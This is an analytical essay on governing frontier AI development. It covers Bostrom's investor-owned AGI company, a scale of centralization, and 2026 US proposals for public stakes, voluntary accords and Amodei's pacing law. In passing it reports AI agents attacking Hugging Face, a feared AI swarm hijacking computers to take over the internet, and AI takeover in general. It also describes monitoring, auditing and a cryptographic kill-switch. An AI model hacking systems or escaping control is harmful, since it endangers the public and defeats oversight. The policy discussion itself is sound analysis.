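The plan depends on investors believing that the United States wouldn't seize AGI Corp once it became enormously valuable. Bostrom thinks it would be a tempting target. Defense contractors protect themselves by spreading factories across important political districts, but an AGI company would employ few people and might be blamed for mass unemployment.

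He suggests public pledges, lobbying, treaties, foreign holding companies for some intellectual property, and data centers in several countries. He also describes a cryptographic safeguard in which several countries would each hold a key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centers, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six, but no fewer, could shut the data centers down by withholding their messages.

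Ownership is supposed to help because politicians and rich people who held shares would want to protect their investment. Bostrom also thinks that property rights are a firmer legal basis than treaties. In wartime agreements, the United States promised Britain full cooperation on atomic energy after 1945, but Congress ended the cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop a bomb at its own expense. American courts will enforce a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty. The Constitution, by contrast, requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue.

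His own examples show the limit of this protection. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux, and the army took the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the taking illegal and awarded about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money, now worth about $2 billion with interest, because they want the land. The Constitution mostly guarantees payment for what is taken. A foreign government that bought shares in AGI Corp for some influence over superintelligence would likewise be owed money if its shares were taken, and a court might rule only after the decisive years had passed.

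In a more recent case, Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app's American business or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Bostrom wants the United States to promise not to force foreign shareholders to sell, but Beijing would have good reason to doubt that promise.

### Two vetoes

In his replies to readers, Bostrom describes the model as "something of a dual veto structure". A dangerous system would go ahead only if both the company and the host government wanted it to, whereas a government project would need only the government's approval. If the company and the government each independently had a 60 percent chance of stopping a reckless release, there would be an 84 percent chance that at least one of them stopped it.

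It is doubtful that the company's and the government's vetoes would be independent. Bostrom points out that the government can already force defense companies to accept its orders, put its own employees in their factories and control what they share with foreigners, so the company's veto might last only until an emergency. Regulators also can't write rules as fast as AI may improve. Bostrom therefore expects that in a fast takeoff the government and the company would need to work very closely together, through regular meetings, officials inside the company or even a formal partnership. That would make the government's veto more effective, but it would also make the two less likely to disagree.

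They would also share some interests. The government would collect taxes on the profits and might depend on the company's systems for defense, so both might prefer to release something risky. Neither would answer to a farmer in Kenya. Still, two bodies that can refuse are better than one, and a company's engineers and directors could make a dispute public in a way that people in a secret program usually can't.

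### How it compares with the Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom compares his model with a national project like the Manhattan Project and with two international ones. He calls the remarks brief and tentative.

| Criterion | Open global investment | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would today's AI companies accept it? | Most readily | Less readily | Less readily | Less readily, though they could win contracts |
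| Public money needed | Possibly none | A massive amount | A massive amount | More than many governments could easily find |
| Legal basis | Company law and property rights | A new organization | A new organization under a treaty | A new organization under a treaty |
| Who can own a stake | Anyone with money, including foreign governments | One country | Member governments | Member governments, roughly in proportion to what they put in |
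| Would it end rival projects by itself? | No | No | No | No |

Bostrom's model does well on the first two rows because it takes the least from the people who now have power. This makes it easier to start but gives the public little new control. A national project would have to ask Congress for money every year, which gives Congress a way to stop it that it wouldn't have with a privately funded company.

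He thinks that CERN would be the hardest to keep secure, since its staff would come from many countries and might have diplomatic protection. He also doubts that it could keep up with a company. A listed company has a milder version of the security problem, because stock market rules can force it to reveal plans that would interest a competitor.

For the fourth row, Bostrom uses the *Gini coefficient*, which runs from 0 when everyone owns the same amount to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stocks. If Americans owned a national project equally among themselves, 4.2 percent of the world's people would own all of it, and the coefficient would be about 1 − 0.042, or 0.96. Stock ownership is slightly less unequal, and taxes on the profits would widen the difference between the two figures. Bostrom doesn't apply the test to Intelsat. If every country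 were in good standing under MacAskill's plan and each government divided its stake equally among its people, the coefficient would probably be between 0.8 and 0.9, depending mostly on who bought the last 23 percent. By this measure, MacAskill's plan would share the money a little more equally than Bostrom's.

Bostrom grants Intelsat two other advantages. A partnership of governments might seem a more fitting way to bring in a new era than a foreign corporation, and other countries could probably negotiate better tax treatment than in his model, where most of the tax would go to the host country.

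### Objections and replies

**Shareholders' votes depend on wealth, and many people have none to invest.** Citizens each have one vote, which they can't sell. If AGI Corp were worth $5 trillion, 1 percent would cost $50 billion, which is more than Kenya's government spends in a year. Bostrom replies that Kenyans would have even less say in an American government project or a private company. He adds that charities, religious organizations and national funds could buy shares for people who can't afford them and let those people decide how to vote. His comparison is fair, but it shows only that the model is less exclusive than some bad alternatives. People who bear the risk without owning shares would still not have authorized anything.

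Bostrom agrees that the chance to invest wouldn't make China give up its own AI programs today, but he hopes it would make them a little less urgent. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs give some idea of the size of this effect. In their example, a country that races alone gets 2 and the one that held back gets 0. If the country that held back owned 20 percent of its rival's winnings, it would get 0.4, and the trust needed for holding back to be the better choice would fall from about 11 percent to about 7 percent.

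If racing alone were worth 9, the shares would help much more. A country that held back would get 1.8 instead of the 1 it would get if both raced, so it should hold back even if it didn't trust its rival at all. But that requires the winner to share a fifth of everything it won. AGI Corp could pay dividends, but it couldn't share a fifth of the military dominance that a government might get from its systems. Shares would most reassure a rival that was worried about money, but China is probably more worried about security.

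**It rewards people for taking risks.** One reader had declined to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation to avoid adding to the danger, and found it hard to accept a plan that would make founders and early investors extremely rich for doing the opposite. Bostrom answers that people invested under the existing rules, so there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterward. He would allow higher taxes on the largest gains, for example an extra 10 percent on those above $1 trillion.

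Another reader's comment about Anthropic seems more damaging. Investing in a leading lab is a moral hazard because the investor loses money when a government regulates the lab strictly. Bostrom counts it as a benefit that influential people around the world would have a financial reason to protect the company from seizure, but they would have the same reason to protect it from a shutdown. A government that wanted to halt development might face opposition from its own wealthiest citizens and from pension funds in 50 countries.

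**Companies serve their owners.** Readers compared AI companies to tobacco and oil companies, and worried that the people running a company might build a superintelligence that favored them over other shareholders. Bostrom replies that officials and charity executives also abuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse. He thinks the answer may depend on who is likely to be in charge.

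**It does nothing about AI that takes over on its own.** Bostrom replies that this worry applies to all the models, and that his at least has two places to stop a dangerous system. The reply works against the three models he compares, but not against a prohibition, which is meant to prevent such a system. He accepts that anyone who wants to stop AGI should choose something else, but he thinks people are more likely to succeed in aligning AI with what they want than in shutting it down.

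### A scale of centralization

Another design mentioned in the Forethought discussion, which a reader attributes to Yoshua Bengio, is a coalition that develops several AGIs at once. Its members would start their training runs at the same time, each on its own cluster, so none would get far ahead. With that included, the plans can be put in order from most to least centralized:

| | Arrangement | Who may develop frontier AI | What changes from the rung above |
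|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One exclusive world project | One body, everywhere | |
| 2 | One exclusive project run by a country or coalition | One body within its territory | Foreign rivals remain, and fewer governments share control |
| 3 | One licensed company open to investors (OGI-1) | One company in the host country | Shareholders own the developer, and the government can block it without running it |
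| 4 | Pre-Training Project | One body for the first stage, several companies afterward | Customers can choose a supplier, and companies compete over the later stages |
| 5 | Coordinated coalition | Several developers that train in step | No single body has the best model |
| 6 | Several companies with a common speed limit | Any company that obeys the limit | Developers plan separately, and a regulator sets the pace |
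| 7 | Several companies with safety rules only (including OGI-N) | Any company that meets the rules | Companies can race again |
| 8 | Unregulated competition | Anyone who can afford the compute | Only customers, lawsuits and the companies' own caution restrain them |

Some plans move along the scale. Belfield's allied partnership would start at rung 7 as another developer and end at rung 2 if it absorbed the other developers. Abecassis and colleagues' project would stay at rung 7. A worldwide prohibition has no place on the scale, because nobody would be developing frontier AI.

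The scale also doesn't measure how much a government is involved or which government is in charge. Forethought points out that a government can work closely with several developers through defense contracts or partnerships, and it could buy shares in all of them. MacAskill's Forethought proposal lists an American project and a UN-led project as separate alternatives, and they would differ greatly in legitimacy even if both banned all rivals.

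In Gan's model, moving from rung 7 to rung 6 reduces risk the most, because one lab does no better than three labs under a common speed limit. The highest rungs would reduce risk further mainly if a regulator couldn't enforce the limit on several companies. Legitimacy changes most between rungs 4 and 5, because rung 5 is the first at which the law doesn't reserve any stage of the work for a single body, though the members of a coalition at that rung could still shut out newcomers.

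Moving up the scale is easier than moving down. A government could get from rung 7 to rung 3 by renewing only one license. Going back would require new companies to hire scattered researchers and build clusters while years behind the leader. The government would also have to overrule AGI Corp's shareholders, many of whom would lose money if the monopoly ended. Under Bostrom's design, the shareholders would include foreign governments and influential people at home.

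## Public ownership and joint slowdowns in the United States in 2026

By the end of November 2026, the American government had not tried to license a single AI developer, but politicians and company leaders had proposed smaller steps toward centralization. Some wanted the public to own part of the AI companies, and others wanted the companies to stay separate but slow down together.

### Shares in the companies

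OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said early in the year that AGI might be better as a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. In April, OpenAI proposed something much smaller, a "Public Wealth Fund" that it would start by donating some of its shares to the government. On June 5, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic was not in talks about a stake.

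In July the press reported that OpenAI had offered a 5 percent stake in itself. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), quotes a value of about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation. That would be about $125 for each American.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted ten times as large a share, and from all the leading companies. At the start of June he announced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the companies, paid in stock. Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms* (2026) traces the idea to two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. They left the rate to politicians but thought it should be high enough to give the public an adequate voice in how companies deal with AI's harms. The fund would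 first pay dividends to all Americans and later help pay for healthcare, education and housing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026). Sanders argues that the companies trained their AI on the public's work without permission or payment.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. He begins with Anthropic's view that regulators should block models above a certain threshold of harm, which he interprets as permission to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model in advance doesn't make smaller harms legal. But companies have a lot of influence over how much danger the public has to accept. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, suggests in its subheading giving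 the owners "$20 and bus fare", and explains that he never meant the government to rescue them.

### Owning, controlling and merging

The size of a government's stake in a company doesn't determine how much control it has. In 2025 the Trump administration converted federal grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, but agreed to be a passive investor without a board seat. It also took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some decisions but gives it no real claim on the profits. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which calls Sanders's plan the worst idea he has ever had, argues that deals like these have made federal ownership feel normal.

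| Proposal | What the government would own | What it would decide | Would it merge the developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% of OpenAI | Little, unless the shares came with special powers | No |
| Sanders's fund | Half of the largest AI companies | It would have votes, board seats and a power to block decisions | No |
| Ackerman's nationalization | The companies | Everything | Only if the government chose to |
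| Aschenbrenner's project (2024) | Perhaps part of a joint venture | Most major decisions | Yes |

None of the 2026 proposals would by itself create a single project. Sanders's plan gives the fund specific powers as well as shares, and the powers matter more. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1 percent of the general votes, so a fund with half of the other voting shares would have only about 25 percent, and the trust would still choose most of the directors.

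Even full nationalization needn't end competition. The American government owns both Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design its nuclear warheads, and it set up Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos. A government that seized three AI companies could likewise run them as rivals. If it merged them and banned newcomers, it would have a single project and the risks of capture that come with one.

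### What public shares would do to the race

Sanders defends his fund mainly as a matter of fairness, but there is also a safety argument for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies compete for a $900 billion market, and one of them could take $90 billion from the other two by skipping safety tests. Its ordinary shareholders would gain $90 billion. A public fund that owned half of all three would gain $45 billion on one holding and lose $45 billion on the others. It would have no commercial reason to let any company skip the tests, and its power to block decisions would let it stop them.

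This works only if the fund owns part of every serious competitor, which it couldn't do in China. Like the shareholders in Bostrom's model, Americans who relied on the fund's dividends might oppose a slowdown. OpenAI's offer has the opposite effect on competition, because the government would own part of one company and profit when that company beat the others. The government would also regulate all of them, a conflict of interest that critics have pointed out.

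Adam Thierer makes the free-market case against all of these plans in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalization, where the government owns the companies, from "soft" nationalization through stakes or profit-sharing deals. In both, he says, officials would decide which companies and methods deserve support, and the market would stagnate. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Someone who wants a slowdown might welcome stagnation, at least if China slowed too. Thierer's objection to officials choosing winners is harder to dismiss, because it also concerns legitimacy.

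Masnick mainly objects to the hypocrisy of Republicans who call Democrats socialists but are now taking shares in companies. He also thinks Trump is in effect demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. He asks how the public would actually get the money, and what would happen to the public if AI shares fell. The charge of pressure has some support, since in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without certain safeguards. A company that gives away shares under such pressure hasn't freely agreed, and a deal with the president needn't involve a vote in Congress.

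Sanders's plan does better on authorization because Congress would have to pass it. Opponents would probably argue in court that it was a seizure without fair payment, or a tax on property that Congress must divide among the states by population. Ackerman's $20 plan would have even less chance in court. If either plan survived, its legitimacy would depend heavily on who could fire the officials in charge. A president who appointed them and could fire them at will would gain a lot of power over the companies.

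### The pacing letter and the accord

The movement for a joint slowdown began inside the AI companies. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", according to an opinion piece by Joel Thayer in Townhall. The signers had no public authority, but the companies can't easily replace them.

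Amodei (2026) answered in September with a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. Progress had become much faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but he argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

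His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, much as bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

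On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because on the same day Trump ordered the government to use "super intelligence" for all AI, as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

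- It will monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

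Thayer writes that the companies agreed to embed outside evaluators. The quoted terms are weaker, since an annual visit from an auditor would satisfy them. The terms also set no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies normally hire their own financial auditors, but in the United States a regulator oversees those auditors and can punish them. Nobody regulates AI auditors in that way yet.

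The accord puts no limit on speed, so in the race models it would change very little. It is voluntary and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That seems right about the race but a little harsh about the rest of the accord, because a board committee that has received a bad report can't later claim ignorance, and the signers accepted that Congress might turn the promises into law.

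### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, is an outside participant.

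The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, so its report is due in early February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement. Under its charter, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report should cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The Force will also consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards.

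The Force can only make recommendations. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress. The lack of congressional backing matters less for a committee that writes a report than it would for a regulator. But if the president later gave the Force power over the companies by executive order, the same few officials could use that power without any legislature's approval.

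### May competitors agree to slow down?

Amodei admitted in September that some kinds of coordination on pace would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The problem is antitrust law, since an agreement between rivals to hold back their products is a classic violation of the Sherman Act of 1890.

Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. In the 1970s an association of American engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that engineers who competed on price would design unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the association in 1978 and refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models by six months, they might lose in court for the same reason.

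Courts are usually more tolerant of shared safety standards, so the companies' regular meetings under the accord are probably legal if they discuss only how to test models. Thayer thinks the accord should end the industry's "dubious" request for an antitrust exemption. He may be right about testing and auditing, but the accord does not limit the pace of development, and the companies would need the exemption to agree on such limits.

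He proposes a second accord in which every developer promises to use at least 75 percent of its compute to serve users. One estimate he cites puts the current share below 40 percent. A company that moved from 40 to 75 percent without adding compute would cut the amount it uses for research and training by more than half. This would seriously limit the pace of development, much more than anything in the first accord. But it would also be an agreement among competitors about how to use their capacity, which would raise the antitrust question again.

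The companies could lawfully slow down in several ways. Each can slow down alone. They can also jointly ask Congress for a law that binds them all, because antitrust law doesn't stop rivals from lobbying together. Congress could also exempt a joint slowdown from antitrust law. The president might be able to act without Congress, since the Defense Production Act lets him approve voluntary agreements between competitors and protects the participants from antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It is less clear that a slowdown would count as national defense.

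An exemption would be the least legitimate of these options. The companies would decide among themselves how much new technology the public gets and when, and they could use the same meetings to keep prices high or newcomers out. A law would at least be public, and anyone it harmed could challenge it in court.

### What Amodei and Altman asked for in November

By November 30, Amodei wanted a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps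 but proposes no specific values.

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because the wait slows research more when new models would speed it up more. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company finishes a new model every 180 days, and that the old model makes its researchers 1.5 times as fast as without AI while the new one makes them twice as fast. If they have to use the old model for the first 90 days, they get about 12 percent less done. If the old model instead makes them twice as fast and the new one ten times as fast, the same wait means they get 40 percent less done.

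The rule would have little effect today but a large one if self-improvement took off. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and that wait would cause a loss of only 2 percent in the first case and 6 percent in the second. The rule's weak point is the phrase "much more capable", because a company might release many small improvements, none of which would trigger the wait unless the agency measured them together.

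Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, which would give the company time to improve security and alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

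The delay is also hard to verify. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to continue, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing. This is some evidence that the delay is real, since false statements to investors carry legal risks. Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

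Rivals showed little sign of following Anthropic's example. Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI had delayed work earlier in the year, but because of its own safety problems.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Their proposal would cap AI's capability, whereas Amodei's waiting period would slow its development. A cap could end the race for an ever larger lead, but companies might still hurry to reach it first. It would also require measuring how far AI had surpassed people and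 finding a way to make China respect the same limit.

### How much safety a domestic law could buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks Amodei's plan is a step in the right direction but far too weak. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. The project wants the country to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

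The disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how long safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, a domestic law might provide much of that time by using up some of the American lead. At six weeks for each new model, Anthropic would need about nine delays to gain a year. If the research takes ten years, a domestic law can't be enough. Amodei also thinks a pause is undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first. Neither side can be sure how long the research will take, but if Amodei is wrong, the United States will have used up its lead without solving the safety problem.

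### Who could overrule the companies

| Measure | Limit on speed | Who authorized it | Who can overrule a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own delays | Six weeks for one training run, 14 days after each new frontier model | Anthropic | Nobody outside it |
| White House accord | None | The president and six companies | Nobody outside it |
| Super Intelligence Force | None so far | The president | Nobody, since it only advises |
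| Amodei's proposed law | A wait of 60 to 90 days, and power to block models | Congress, if it passes the law | A government agency |

The law is much the best of the four on accountability because only it would give an outsider the final say. Amodei would also let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state ones. A state could then protect its residents if the federal agency became too friendly with the companies.

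Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says the regulator is the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that regulating companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out newcomers.

The complaint about a closed club is partly right. A newcomer that reached the frontier would face the full cost of compliance. If that were $200 million a year, an invented figure, it would take 0.4 percent of a company's revenue at $50 billion and 40 percent at $500 million. Congress could reduce the problem by paying for the evaluators or charging companies according to their size. However, Amodei would exempt smaller companies, and the waiting period would burden whoever had the most capable model, which could help followers catch up.

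The complaint about the regulator seems more serious, especially if the government also owned shares. An agency that answered to the president could block all models except those of the company that had given the government a 5 percent stake. Chan and colleagues warned about this danger. Amodei's law would be much safer if the agency's leaders had fixed terms, had to publish their reasons and could not own a stake in any developer.

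### The new Congress

In June, the Free Beacon dismissed Sanders's plan as mostly posturing because Democrats were in the minority in both houses. Sweeping Democratic victories in the November elections made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times. The new Congress meets in January 2027, but a Democratic majority couldn't enact the plan alone, because Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029 and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Trump has supported public stakes in AI companies, but those he discussed with OpenAI were donations rather than a tax.

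Thayer cites a September poll in which most respondents, including Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to superintelligence development. Amodei's law would do much less, so voters might find it too weak. But Trump has said regulation shouldn't stifle AI, and he may refuse to sign even a modest speed limit. The Force's report, due soon after the new Congress meets, could show whether he would accept any binding rules.
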